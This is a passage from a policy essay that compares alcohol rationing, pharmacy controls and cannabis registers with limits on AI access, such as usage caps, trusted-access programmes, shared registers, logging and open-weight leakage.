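Raising prices is probably the most effective way for a government to reduce sales without closing shops. Nelson combined the results of 182 studies and corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print large effects more readily than small ones. He estimates that a 10 per cent rise in the price of all alcohol cuts consumption by about 5 per cent. The same rise in the price of a single type of drink cuts consumption by 3 per cent for beer, 4.5 per cent for wine and 5.5 per cent for spirits. The estimates for these three drinks are more than a quarter lower than those researchers commonly use, so a government would need larger tax rises than it might expect.

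A minimum price affects only the cheapest drinks. Scotland introduced one in 2018, at 50 pence per 10 ml of pure alcohol. Gapstur and colleagues report that after three years it had reduced sales per adult by 3 per cent, about as much as Saturday opening raised them in Sweden.

### Advertising

In 1975 Norway banned advertising in all media for drinks stronger than 2.5 per cent alcohol. Gapstur and colleagues cite an estimate that the ban reduced drinking by 7.1 per cent. In a comparison of 17 wealthy countries, those that banned broadcast advertising drank 3.8 per cent less. But one Canadian province banned alcohol advertising for 14 months in the early 1970s without any detectable fall in consumption.

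The two large reviews reach different conclusions. Gapstur and colleagues consider the evidence for strong marketing bans sufficient, while Guindon and colleagues found too little research on marketing rules to draw any conclusion. Almost all of the research predates online advertising.

### Caps, prices and time limits for AI

The AI equivalents of these levers are usage caps, per-use charges and time limits. They are easy to apply to hosted access, because the provider already counts every message. The provider can also aim a limit at heavy users, which an alcohol shop cannot do without recording each customer's purchases. A cap of two hours a day would not affect someone who chats for ten minutes, whereas a tax on wine also falls on people who drink one glass a week.

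A general limit affects harm from volume differently from harm from rare misuse. To illustrate harm from volume with invented numbers, suppose a million people each use a chatbot for 100 hours a year, and one person develops a serious dependence for every 10,000 hours of use. That makes 10,000 cases a year. If a limit cuts average use by 20 per cent and harm stays in proportion to use, the number of cases will also fall by 20 per cent, to 8,000.

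Suppose that five of the million users are planning an attack, and that each needs 30 hours of help from the model and has a 2 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6 per cent. After the cut, each attacker still has 80 hours, so this chance stays the same. Even if the inconvenience made each attempt a tenth less likely to succeed, the overall chance would fall only to 8.7 per cent. A provider that identified and refused four of the five would reduce it to 2 per cent, and everyone else could keep their 100 hours.

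A cap could stop the attackers only if it allowed less than 30 hours a year, which would take away more than 70 per cent of everyone's use. The attackers could also open second accounts.

Some misuse depends on volume. A fraudster who uses a model to write to a million strangers needs a million messages, so a small charge for each one would reduce the profit. The same applies to an intruder who sets thousands of AI agents to search other people's systems for weak points. Limits on quantity can therefore help against large-scale crime, but they do little against someone who needs only a few good answers, such as the designer of a biological weapon.

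### Heavy use of chatbots

Dependence on companion chatbots is the AI harm that most resembles harm from drinking. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied it in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), which analysed more than 3 million conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. A small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. Very heavy users also reported more signs of dependence.

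*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it, and they spent less time with other people. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, but participants decided how long to talk. Lonely people may talk to chatbots more, so the experiment does not prove that limiting their use would help them.

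Severe cases appear to be rare as a share of all use. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15 per cent of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, or over a million of the more than 800 million weekly users at the time. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for the risk of distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions. It found a severe risk in fewer than one in a thousand, but the problem grew over time and users rated such conversations more highly than others. A provider that judges its chatbot by customer satisfaction could therefore make the problem worse.

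These findings suggest that dependence resembles harm from volume, since a small risk across a vast amount of use produces many cases. Nobody has yet shown that light and heavy chatbot users raise and lower their use together, as drinkers tend to. If they do not, a limit on heavy use would work better than a general one.

Experience with video games suggests that time limits are hard to enforce. In 2019 China limited players under 18 to an hour and a half a day. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) examined 7 billion hours of play and found no fall in heavy gaming. A player who reaches the limit in one game can switch to another or borrow an adult's account. Chatbot users could do the same, unless one seller or a shared register counted their hours across every service.

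### Prices that fall thirteenfold a year

A government that tried to restrain AI through price would have to counter a steep fall in costs. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

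At the average rate, falling prices would take a little over three months to cancel out a tax that doubled the price of a model. An attack that needed $10,000 of AI use today would need about $770 in a year and $60 in two years. Customers who always want the newest model may not see their bills fall this quickly, but running a companion chatbot or writing fraudulent letters does not require the newest model.

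A charge for each hour of conversation would keep its effect longer than a tax on the price of computing. As AI progress makes words cheaper to produce, the tax on an hour of conversation would shrink, but a person who spends four hours a day with a chatbot would still pay for four hours. An hourly charge would suit the problem of dependence, because the harm there probably depends on the user's time.

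## Deciding who may buy: ration books and pharmacies

Higher prices and shorter hours restrict every customer alike. A seller can also refuse some customers and set personal limits for others. Sweden sold spirits this way for about forty years, and pharmacies still sell stronger medicines this way.

### Sweden's ration book

In 1901 a member of the Swedish parliament, Sam Söderberg, proposed treating spirits like explosives. Buyers would need a permit and would have to sign for the quantity, the date and their address. Parliament rejected the motion, but the Stockholm doctor Ivan Bratt revived the idea a few years later (Rask 2025, *In Sweden we have a System*). Prohibition was then close to becoming law. Nearly two million people, 56 per cent of Swedish adults, signed a petition for it over the winter of 1909 to 1910.

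Bratt offered a middle way. He thought the problem was misuse, not the total amount Swedes drank. He wanted many small shops, each with its own list of customers whom the staff would get to know, and he would have withdrawn permits to buy only from people who misbehaved.

Gothenburg and Stockholm limited purchases differently. From October 1912, Gothenburg gave a certificate to any man over 21 without an official record of drunkenness. The shop recorded his purchases and cut him off if he exceeded a certain amount, usually eight litres a month, and could not give a good reason. Stockholm, where Bratt ran the company, set a limit in advance from 1914, at first 16 litres a quarter. The company soon added a limit of one litre every five days. *Sweden*, a handbook from 1914, describes the Stockholm customer's "pass book", which Swedes called the *motbok*.

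The national law of 1917 adopted fixed quotas like Stockholm's because the temperance movement insisted on them. It allowed at most four litres of spirits a month, and the limit fell to three in 1941. Parliament had already divided the country into control areas so that someone refused in one town could not buy from the company in the next.

Applicants filled in a long form, and the companies collected information on their family, income, taxes and police records. According to *The Alcohol Problem*, an older English account, the Stockholm company asked the authorities whether applicants were suitable. The table shows the usual rules as Rask describes them.

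| Applicant | Usual rule for spirits |
|---|---|
| Man aged 25 or over, or 21 if married | One litre a month at first, more if he gave good reasons |
| Married woman | No book if her husband had one |
| Unmarried woman | A smaller ration, often one or two litres a quarter |
| Person convicted of drunkenness | Book withdrawn for a time |
| Person who had not paid tax or who received poor relief | Book withdrawn |
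| Pensioner | Ration often reduced |
| Resident of an old people's home | Book withdrawn |

Several of these rules had little to do with drinking. A sober widow got less than a sober bachelor, and a man who lost his job and went on poor relief lost his right to buy *brännvin*. Bratt said the system was one-tenth law and nine-tenths application. The companies judged similar requests differently, and an applicant's income and social standing often affected the result.

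As early as 1920, an official committee pointed out that the companies controlled who bought a bottle but not who drank it. It also found that people the companies refused had become a kind of underclass and bitterly resented it. The committee's main objection was that the ration book made drinking more popular. People who had barely cared about spirits applied for a book because everyone else had one, then bought the full ration so as not to waste it.

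People without a book committed about 75 per cent of drunkenness offences. Critics took this as proof that people refused a book could still get spirits, and they clearly could. But the companies took books away from people caught drunk, so heavy drinkers would have been overrepresented among those without one even if the system had worked well.

People also trade their rations. Greenland rationed alcohol from 1979, giving each adult 72 points a month, and a small bottle of beer used one point. People who did not drink could sell their points, and some charged up to 25 Danish kroner a point.

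### What happened after 1955

Parliament voted in 1954 to abolish the ration book system, which cost about 10 million kronor a year to run, and the change took effect in October 1955. Anyone over 21 could then buy as much alcohol as they liked, unless the authorities had barred them for misuse. The government also raised taxes, and spirits prices had risen more than 40 per cent by 1958.

*Righteousness or the right to drink*, a study of the debate in Sweden and Finland, reports that Swedes drank much more after Sweden abolished rationing in 1955 and that drunkenness offences doubled. The effect on heavy drinkers lasted longest. The sociologist Thor Norström studied it in 1987 and summarises his results in *Konsumtionsfördelning och alkoholskador*. Spirits had been cheap within the ration, but heavy drinkers who wanted more had to pay restaurant or black-market prices. After abolition, moderate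 drinkers paid more for what they drank, while heavy drinkers paid less for bottles beyond the old ration.

The survey data fit this account. Norström measures how unequally people drink with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average. For men's purchases of spirits, it rose from 0.49 in 1946 to 1.54 in 1967. For men's reported drinking of all alcohol, it rose from 0.88 just before abolition to 1.24 in 1967. The ration book had kept down the number of heavy drinkers more than the average amount people drank.

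Between 1954 and 1980 alcohol consumption in Sweden rose by 34 per cent, but deaths from cirrhosis tripled. Norström compared two projections for men that used the same average consumption. One assumed that drinking had stayed as evenly spread as it was under the ration book, and the other allowed for the shift towards heavy drinkers. The difference between them accounted for most or all of the exceptional rise in deaths, depending on how strongly he assumed average drinking affects cirrhosis.

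The estimate has weaknesses. Norström had to take the effect of average drinking from other countries, and the 1967 survey came twelve years after abolition, when grocers were already selling medium beer. But no other country with a similar rise in drinking saw cirrhosis deaths grow so fast, and the explanation fits the fact that cirrhosis is heavily concentrated among the heaviest drinkers.

The Swedish case is an exception to the total consumption theory, under which a population's light and heavy drinkers tend to increase or reduce their drinking together. The ration book limited how much the heaviest drinkers drank but left average drinking fairly high. Lenke (1990) notes in *Svensk alkoholpolitik i historiskt perspektiv* that Swedes under rationing drank about twice as much as Danes and Britons, whose governments relied on high taxes instead.

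Norström still preferred general restrictions, partly because moderate drinkers account for so many of the lesser problems and partly because he could think of few practical ways to restrain only the heaviest drinkers. He liked the idea, in principle, of charging more for the last drink than the first, but he thought such progressive prices were unrealistic. They would be easy to apply to hosted AI. A companion chatbot could be free for the first hour a day and expensive after the third, without anyone having to ask about a user's income or character.

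### How a pharmacy decides

The Bratt companies alone decided whether a customer was fit to buy. For stronger medicines, a doctor and a pharmacist can each refuse, and they usually work for different employers.

StatPearls, a medical reference work, sets out the American rules on controlled drugs. The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 requires anyone who makes, distributes or dispenses these drugs to register with the federal government, and pharmacies must renew their registration every three years. A prescription is valid only if a practitioner issued it in the usual course of practice and for a legitimate medical purpose. A pharmacist who fills an invalid prescription can be punished, even if a doctor signed it. Pharmacies must report significant thefts or losses to the police and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), and may not give anyone with a drug felony a job with access to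 the drugs.

The rules are stricter for more dangerous drugs. A patient needs a new prescription for each supply of a drug such as morphine or oxycodone, but can refill a prescription for a milder sedative up to five times in six months.

Each prescriber has a registration number that a pharmacist can check by arithmetic. In the number AB1234563, the first, third and fifth digits add up to 9. The second, fourth and sixth add up to 12, which is doubled to 24. The total is 33, and its last digit, 3, matches the last digit of the registration number. This check catches a careless forger but can't show whether the doctor is honest.

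Some products need no prescription, but each person may buy only a limited amount. Since 2006 Americans may buy no more than 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams a month of pseudoephedrine, a cold remedy that criminals use to make methamphetamine. Shops must record each sale. At first, gangs could send buyers from shop to shop, so many states joined an electronic log that checks a buyer's purchases across all participating shops and blocks any sale over the limit.

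The log did not solve the problem, because the gangs recruited more buyers or gave them false identity papers. In 2013 the US Government Accountability Office reported that the number of methamphetamine laboratories had not fallen overall in states that relied on electronic tracking. In Oregon, which had required a prescription since 2006, the number found fell by more than 90 per cent from its peak. Numbers also fell in some neighbouring states, so the prescription rule was probably not the only cause. Still, a doctor's judgement seems to have been harder to evade than a quota.

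### Codeine in Australia

Until 1 February 2018, Australians could buy low-strength codeine, an opioid painkiller, from a pharmacy without a prescription. Codeine-related deaths had risen from 3.5 to 8.7 per million people between 2000 and 2009. The pharmacists' trade body had set up a voluntary system for spotting customers who went from pharmacy to pharmacy, but the regulator decided this was not enough and required a prescription for every codeine product.

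Researchers at the University of Sydney compared overdoses and sales before and after the change. They left out the thirteen months before it took effect, when doctors and patients already knew it was coming. Their overdose figures come from the New South Wales poisons centre, which takes about half of Australia's poisoning calls. The table also includes the result of a separate sewage study.

| Measure | Change |
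|---|---|
| Intentional overdoses involving codeine | −51% |
| Overdoses involving low-strength codeine | −79% |
| Sales of low-strength codeine | −87% |
| Sales of high-strength codeine | No significant change |
| Codeine found in wastewater nationally | −37% |

The confidence interval for the fall in all codeine overdoses runs from 23 to 79 per cent, so the fall is clear but its size is uncertain. Painaustralia's *Codeine use and harms in Australia* adds that total codeine use, measured by sales, fell by almost half. InDaily Queensland's *Codeine use plunges by a third following over-the-counter sales ban* (2022) reports a smaller fall based on wastewater, which measures what people took rather than what pharmacies ordered. Harris, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Rescheduling codeine‐containing analgesics reduced codeine‐related hospital presentations*, also found fewer codeine cases at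 their hospital toxicology unit.

Critics had expected patients to crowd into doctors' surgeries or switch to stronger drugs. Cangadis‐Douglass, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of codeine rescheduling on prescribing of codeine and other opioids*, examined records from 464 general practices in Victoria. Codeine prescribing rose by 76 patients per 10,000 in the first month, then gradually fell back to its earlier level. Prescribing of other opioids did not change. *The impact of codeine rescheduling on non-opioid analgesic use* followed people who regularly used codeine and found that a year later they were taking less paracetamol and ibuprofen than before.

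Most former customers apparently never asked a doctor for codeine, so the rule seems to have worked mainly by making the drug less convenient to get, and much less by having doctors identify the people at risk. Inconvenience is enough for a drug that people overuse out of habit. It would do less to stop someone who badly wants the product for a crime and is willing to make an appointment and lie to the doctor.

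After the rule took effect, people in the least disadvantaged areas were more likely to get codeine prescriptions than those in the most disadvantaged, as were people in cities compared with those in smaller towns. A doctor's appointment takes time and often costs money, so a check that is formally the same for everyone can still favour the better off.

### American pharmacies and opioids

The United States required both a prescriber and a dispenser for opioids, along with registration and detailed records, and it still had an opioid epidemic. In 2012 American pharmacies filled about 255 million opioid prescriptions, or 81 for every 100 people.

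Pharmacists know the warning signs that a prescription may not be legitimate, such as a customer who has driven for hours, offers cash, or has a prescription for the same mix of opioid, sedative and muscle relaxant as everyone else from the same clinic. The law requires the pharmacist to resolve such doubts before dispensing. In 2012 the DEA revoked the registrations of two CVS pharmacies in Sanford, Florida, for failing to do so, and a year later Walgreens paid $80 million to settle federal claims about its handling of opioids.

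In August 2022 a federal judge found that Walgreens had helped cause San Francisco's opioid crisis by filling suspicious prescriptions without proper checks, and that it had not given its pharmacists enough time to make those checks. Later that year CVS, Walgreens and Walmart agreed to pay about $13.8 billion in total to settle claims by states and local governments, without admitting wrongdoing. In April 2025 Walgreens agreed to pay the federal government up to $350 million over allegations that it had knowingly filled millions of unlawful prescriptions.

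The chains argued that licensed doctors had written the prescriptions and that pharmacists should not second-guess them. Courts have not always held the chains liable. An Ohio jury found against the three companies in 2021, and the judge awarded two counties $650 million, but the state's supreme court ruled in December 2024 that Ohio law did not allow the claims.

The chains' defence shows how two checks can turn into one. Suppose a doctor and a pharmacist each catch 90 per cent of dishonest patients. If they decide independently, one dishonest patient in 100 gets the drug. If the pharmacist fills whatever the doctor signs, ten do, and the second check provides only a false sense of safety.

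The records did not help much either, because few people acted on them. The DEA's database, which tracked opioid shipments to individual pharmacies, recorded 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills going to American pharmacies between 2006 and 2012. Wholesalers sent nearly nine million hydrocodone pills in two years to a single pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia, a town of about 400 people. In a later settlement, the three largest wholesalers agreed to pay for a clearinghouse that would combine their data, so that a pharmacy refused by one could no longer switch to another unnoticed.

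Tighter control also harmed people. In 2019 the Food and Drug Administration warned doctors against cutting patients off opioids suddenly, after reports of severe withdrawal, uncontrolled pain and suicide. Other users switched to heroin and illicit fentanyl. A pharmacist who refuses more prescriptions will stop more misuse but also hurt more people who need the medicine.

### Sweden gives up its pharmacy monopoly

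Sweden had run all its pharmacies through a state company, Apoteket, since the early 1970s. In 2005 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the monopoly broke EU law because Apoteket's process for choosing products did not rule out discrimination against foreign suppliers. In 2009 a centre-right government opened the market to private firms and sold about half of the state's pharmacies. The number of pharmacies rose from about 930 to roughly 1,300 within four years, and many kept longer hours.

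The change made medicines easier to get without loosening control of the stronger ones. Doctors still had to prescribe those, and private pharmacies needed a licence that the regulator could withdraw. Private pharmacies compete for customers, but they all use one national prescription database, which the government kept in public hands. A doctor sends the prescription to the database, and any pharmacy in the country can fill it and mark it as used, so the patient can't present it again at another chain.

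Control loosened for weaker medicines. From November 2009 grocers and petrol stations could sell some non-prescription drugs, including paracetamol, which can destroy the liver in overdose. Poisonings rose, and in November 2015 the medicines regulator restricted paracetamol tablets to pharmacies again. The rise may have had other causes, since grocers accounted for only part of the sales. The government reversed this change in where the tablets could be sold, but not the 2009 change in who owned the pharmacies.

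### Uruguay's registered cannabis buyers

Uruguay combines a pharmacy with something like a ration book. Under its 2013 law, adult citizens and permanent residents who want cannabis must register with a state institute and choose only one of three sources: growing it at home, joining a club, or buying it in a pharmacy. Pharmacy customers need no prescription and may buy up to 10 grams a week and 40 grams a month. At the counter, a fingerprint reader connected to the state's register shows whether the buyer has any allowance left.

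Like the Swedish *motbok*, the register gives each person a quota that applies at every shop, but without regard to income or conduct. Men and women have the same limit, and nobody loses access by falling behind on tax. The state also licenses the growers and sets the price.

The quota is less effective at reaching users. When pharmacy sales began in July 2017, about 5,000 of Uruguay's roughly 3.4 million people had registered, and only 16 pharmacies took part. Some pharmacies soon withdrew because banks with American ties threatened to close their accounts. The number of registered buyers has since grown many times over, but most Uruguayan users still get cannabis outside the legal system. Some dislike the weaker varieties or live far from a participating pharmacy, and others do not want their names and fingerprints on a government list of drug users.

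A study that compared Uruguay with a statistical stand-in built from Chilean data found no sign that legalisation had led more teenagers to use cannabis. The finding is reassuring, but the study covers only the first years and can't separate the effect of the register from that of the rest of the law.

### AI companies as pharmacies

The programmes that OpenAI and Anthropic run for cybersecurity and biology already look something like pharmacies. The table compares them with an American pharmacy selling opioids.

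| Question | Pharmacy | Trusted access programme |
|---|---|---|
| Who vouches for the need? | A licensed doctor | The applicant, with documents such as contracts, accreditations and references |
| Who makes the final decision? | A pharmacist | The company that made the model |
| What does a careless gatekeeper risk? | Fines, prosecution or loss of registration | Lawsuits, lost reputation and government pressure, but no licence to lose |
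| Does one seller see purchases from another? | Yes, through state prescription databases | No public sign of a shared register |
| Can the seller see what happens next? | No | Yes, with hosted access |

The biggest gap is that no one fills the prescriber's role. When a security firm applies for Claude Mythos, it explains its own need, and Anthropic, which will be paid for the access, decides whether to believe it. A separate body could vouch for applicants. Universities already have committees that review risky experiments with microbes, and such a committee could certify that a virologist's project is real. Accreditation bodies and national cybersecurity agencies could do the same for companies that test the security of other people's systems.

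Vouching would be worthless unless the vouching body risked something when it was wrong. A doctor who signs anything can be struck off, but the American opioid cases show that this threat is weak if nobody checks for patterns in what doctors sign. A regulator would need to compare how often each university or accreditation body vouched for someone who then misused a model.

Sharing records between sellers also matters, because a customer suspended by one company can apply to the other. The companies may warn each other about particular attackers, but neither describes a shared list of the people it has refused or suspended. The Swedish control areas, the American pseudoephedrine log and the Uruguayan register all exist because buyers can easily escape a limit that applies to only one seller.

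### Giving defenders a head start

In cybersecurity, refusing an honest customer can also make other people less safe, because the customer may be trying to protect something. *Asymmetry by Design* (June 2025), a report by Ee, Covino and colleagues for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, focuses on this problem. It proposes "differential access", in which AI developers shape who gets new cyber abilities so that defenders benefit more than attackers.

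They describe three approaches, which become stricter as the risk rises:

- *Promote Access*, for abilities with little potential for harm, means offering them widely and helping defenders to use them.
- *Manage Access* means opening riskier abilities to some users and not others, according to who they are and what they do.
- *Deny by Default* means keeping the most dangerous abilities from nearly everyone, with exceptions for selected defenders.

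A developer would choose among them based on what the model can do, how capable the defenders are and what role they play, and how it could enforce the limits. All three approaches, even the strictest, give defenders priority. The reasoning is that attackers will probably get similar abilities eventually, from another company or a stolen or open-weight model, so defenders should use the time before then to repair their systems.

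OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, launched eight months later, resembles *Manage Access*. Anthropic's first, small release of Mythos to organisations that secure critical software was closer to *Deny by Default*. A doctor writing a prescription considers whether the drug will benefit the patient, but a developer following Ee and colleagues would also consider how many other people a customer protects. The maintainers of widely used free software might deserve access before a large company that only wants to test its own website.

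The idea depends on defenders making good use of their head start. A hospital with one overworked technician may be unable to fix 500 flaws, even with a list of them. Skilled organisations are the easiest to approve, so a scheme based on proven competence would tend to help banks first and small hospitals last. Developers could reach small organisations by selling the restricted ability to a few security firms that serve many of them, though each firm would become a more attractive target for thieves.

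### A million applicants

Even an accurate check makes many mistakes when nearly everyone it examines is honest. In a hypothetical example, 1,000,000 people apply for a restricted ability and 100 of them are malicious. A check that stops 90 per cent of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 5 per cent of the rest would stop 90 malicious people and refuse 49,995 honest ones.

| | Malicious | Honest | Total |
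|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
| Refused | 90 | 49,995 | 50,085 |
| Admitted | 10 | 949,905 | 949,915 |

The check is valuable even though only about one in 556 refused applicants is malicious. If each malicious user who gets in has a 2 per cent chance of carrying out an attack, cutting the number of such users from 100 to ten lowers the chance of at least one attack from 87 per cent to 18 per cent. A reviewer who looked closely at a random refusal would almost always find an honest person, and might therefore conclude that the check was far too strict.

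Whether that is worth 49,995 refusals depends on what the refused people lose. If they can still use the ordinary model, most will lose little. If many of them defend hospitals and power stations, the refusals may allow attacks to succeed, and a stricter check could do more harm than good.

The check is less effective when several companies sell access. If three companies each run a check this accurate, and their mistakes are independent, a malicious applicant who tries all three has a 27 per cent chance of being admitted by at least one. About 27 malicious users would then get in instead of ten. Honest applicants would also benefit from the extra chances, but probably less than if the mistakes were independent, because someone without formal credentials will tend to fail every company's check for the same reason. A shared register would bring the number of malicious users back towards ten,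 but it would also make one company's mistake final everywhere.

### What proof of need adds

Asking for proof of need can help more than improving the check, because fewer people then have to be checked. Suppose only 20,000 of the honest applicants do work that requires the restricted ability, and the rest drop out when asked for evidence. Suppose also that 80 of the 100 malicious applicants can't produce convincing documents. The same check then examines 20,000 honest and 20 malicious applicants. It wrongly refuses 1,000 honest applicants and admits two malicious ones. The people who dropped out keep the ordinary model and lose almost nothing, as long as they didn't need the restricted one.

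Students, hobbyists and amateur researchers would lose out because curiosity is not a recognised need, even though some of them find important weaknesses in software. Applicants in countries with few accreditation bodies would also struggle to prove a good purpose. In the Bratt years, the companies likewise refused married women and poor relief recipients for reasons that had little to do with the danger they posed.

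Requiring proof of need does not stop an insider either. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He would have passed any test of professional need. The ID checks, references and background checks that the AI companies use would have the same weakness.

### What logging and revocation add

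A seller that can monitor what customers do can admit people more readily. Gothenburg's first scheme let men buy and asked questions only when the record looked odd. Hosted access to AI allows far more precise monitoring, because the provider sees each request, whereas the shop in Gothenburg saw only the number of litres.

Suppose monitoring in the example catches half of the ten malicious users before they succeed. Five remain, and the chance of at least one attack falls from 18 to about 10 per cent. If monitoring also wrongly suspends one honest user in 1,000, about 950 people will temporarily lose access. Suspending them does much less harm than refusing 49,995 people at the start, particularly if they can appeal quickly.

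Revoking access works best against attacks that need the model throughout. If someone directs AI agents against a company's network for a week, cutting off access on the second day can end the attack. But closing an account doesn't stop a would-be poisoner who has already received the one instruction they needed, just as a pharmacy can't recall a tablet the patient has swallowed. For dangerous biological knowledge, most of the protection therefore has to come before the model gives its first answer.

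The American opioid crisis shows the risk of relying on sales records. The DEA knew how many pills went to Kermit, West Virginia, but the shipments continued. AI companies can search their records automatically, which the DEA could hardly do at the time, but someone still has to decide that a pattern is serious and be willing to lose the customer.

### The cost to privacy

The Bratt companies kept records of what customers drank and earned, whether they had paid their tax and whether they had been in trouble with the police. These records offended people even when the companies used them only to set a ration. Critics called the companies a state within the state and complained that customers could not appeal against their decisions.

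An AI provider's logs reveal much more than a record of alcohol purchases does. A security firm's requests may describe its clients' unfixed security weaknesses, and a biologist's may contain unpublished research. Anthropic normally keeps such data for only 30 days, but a thief who broke in during that time could learn ways to attack many of the organisations the programme was meant to protect.

A shared register of approved users need not record what they ask AI models. Uruguay's pharmacies need to know only whether a buyer has any of the month's cannabis allowance left. Similarly, AI companies could check whether a person holds a valid approval, or has lost one, without seeing what that person asked another company's model. The body running the register would still know who had applied for help with viruses or software attacks, and governments and employers would be interested in that list.

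Some honest people will avoid any system that records them. Uruguay's unregistered cannabis users can turn to a dealer, and security researchers who distrust the checks can download an open-weight model and use it without being logged.

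## Smuggling, online sellers and open-weight models

People who can't or won't buy from a monopoly often find another source. For alcohol in the Nordic countries, that may be a smuggler, a ferry shop or a Danish website. For AI, the alternative is usually an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run beyond the developer's control. The alcohol monopolies have operated alongside outside suppliers for decades, but a model available outside a monopoly is a harder problem because one copy can be duplicated for everyone.

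### Smuggling under prohibition

Finland banned alcohol from 1919 to 1932. Smugglers brought raw spirit from Estonia and Germany through thousands of coastal islands that the police could not watch, and home distillers supplied people inland. In a referendum in December 1931, about 70 per cent of voters chose to end the ban. Norway and Iceland also had bans, but with legal exceptions. Norwegian doctors prescribed large amounts of spirits as medicine, and Iceland allowed Spanish wine again in 1922 because Spain threatened to stop buying its salted fish.

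A government alcohol monopoly leaves smugglers only the customers who object to its prices, opening hours or age checks, instead of the whole market they would have under a ban. Most drinkers prefer to buy from a legal shop.

### What Swedes drink outside the system

When Sweden joined the European Union in 1995, it negotiated the right to keep tight limits on how much alcohol travellers could bring home. Those limits ended in 2004, and Swedes could then fill a car with cheap beer in Germany for their own use. Researchers call this alcohol unrecorded because it does not appear in national sales figures.

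*Alkoholkonsumtionen 2025* (Trolldal, 2026) estimates how much of it Swedes drink. The table gives litres of pure alcohol per person aged 15 or over. The 2025 figures are preliminary.

| Source | 2019 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systembolaget | 5.82 | 6.05 | 5.86 |
| Restaurants | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.0 |
| Weaker beer from grocers | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.3 |
| Travellers' imports | 1.04 | 0.61 | 0.6 |
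| Smuggled alcohol | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.1 |
| Home-made alcohol | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| Online sellers other than Systembolaget | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| Total | 8.98 | 8.40 | 8.2 |

Unrecorded alcohol fell from 1.84 litres in 2019 to about 1.2 in 2023 and 1.0 in 2025, when it made up 12 per cent of all the alcohol Swedes drank. The pandemic interrupted shopping trips abroad, and a weak krona later reduced the savings from them. Both may have contributed to the fall, though the survey does not test either explanation.

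Legal sales barely changed between 2019 and 2025, so people who gave up smuggled and imported alcohol do not seem to have replaced it with the same amount from Systembolaget. Swedes may have been cutting back anyway, but the figures fit the view that cheap alcohol from outside the system adds to drinking and does not merely replace legal purchases.

The estimates come from a survey of about 18,000 people a year. People forget or understate what they drink, so the researchers compare what respondents say they bought at Systembolaget with what it sold, and scale up the unrecorded amounts to match. Systembolaget pays for the alcohol part of the survey (Trolldal and Åkerblad, 2025, *Alkoholkonsumtionen i Sverige 2001–2024*). It has an interest in a low estimate of smuggling, although the researchers check the answers against its own sales.

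People who bypass their own country's monopoly can end up buying from another country's. Norwegians spent 1.9 billion kronor at Systembolaget in 2025, 4.0 per cent of its turnover, according to CAN (2026), the Swedish alcohol research body where Trolldal works. What Swedes drink abroad roughly offsets these purchases in the Swedish totals.

Finland's figures are more contested. A critic of the Finnish monopoly argues in *Statement on the government's proposal to amend the Alcohol Act* that Finns buy almost as much alcohol abroad as at home. The official survey asks 500 people every two weeks, and the critic calculates that only about 16 of them will have been abroad in that time, which is a fair criticism. But the critic's own estimate relies on ferry revenues and several guesses, and it seems too high. It would mean that the average Finn aged 15 or over drinks about 13 litres of pure alcohol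 a year, well above the 10.4 litres estimated for 2018.

### Web shops and farm shops

Winefinder, a Danish company with a Swedish parent, sold wine online to Swedes and hired a carrier to deliver it to their homes. Systembolaget sued, arguing that this was retail trade in Sweden and therefore its exclusive right. Winefinder replied that each customer was importing wine privately, as EU law allows, with the help of a carrier.

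The first court agreed with Systembolaget, according to Grotenfelt's *New judgement regarding the Swedish alcohol monopoly*. An appeal court decided in 2022 that the sale took place in Denmark, and on 7 July 2023 the Swedish Supreme Court also ruled for Winefinder. According to the Supreme Court's *A judgment on the marketing and sale of wine from abroad* (2023), the Danish company bought IT, finance and customer service from its Swedish parent, but nothing showed that it carried out any selling in Sweden. The court treated the deliveries as a lawful form of private import. Systembolaget then withdrew a similar case against the wine app Vivino, according to Konkurrensverket (2023).

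The ruling has taken little business from the state shops. Trolldal and Åkerblad counted 53 distance sellers, nearly all selling wine. Online purchases from these sellers fell by 28 per cent in 2024 and rose by 46 per cent in 2025, which only returned them to their 2020 to 2022 level. They account for about 2 per cent of the alcohol drunk in Sweden.

The dispute is sharper in Iceland, where web shops registered abroad sell alcohol to Icelanders. Some sell from stock already in the country, so beer can arrive within the hour. The state monopoly regards this as illegal retail. A Reykjavík court dismissed its case against one seller in 2022 without ruling on whether the sales were lawful.

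Sweden itself opened another small gap in its monopoly on 1 June 2025, when it began allowing breweries, vineyards and distilleries with a permit to sell limited amounts to visitors who take part in a tour or talk. The authorities granted 150 permits in 2025, compared with more than 14,000 licences to serve alcohol in bars and restaurants, and Trolldal expects the volume to be small. WHO considers farm sales a minor threat to health, but sees a larger danger in easy online ordering and home delivery. It also worries that every exception weakens the legal case for an exclusive seller.

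### Why a partial leak is tolerable

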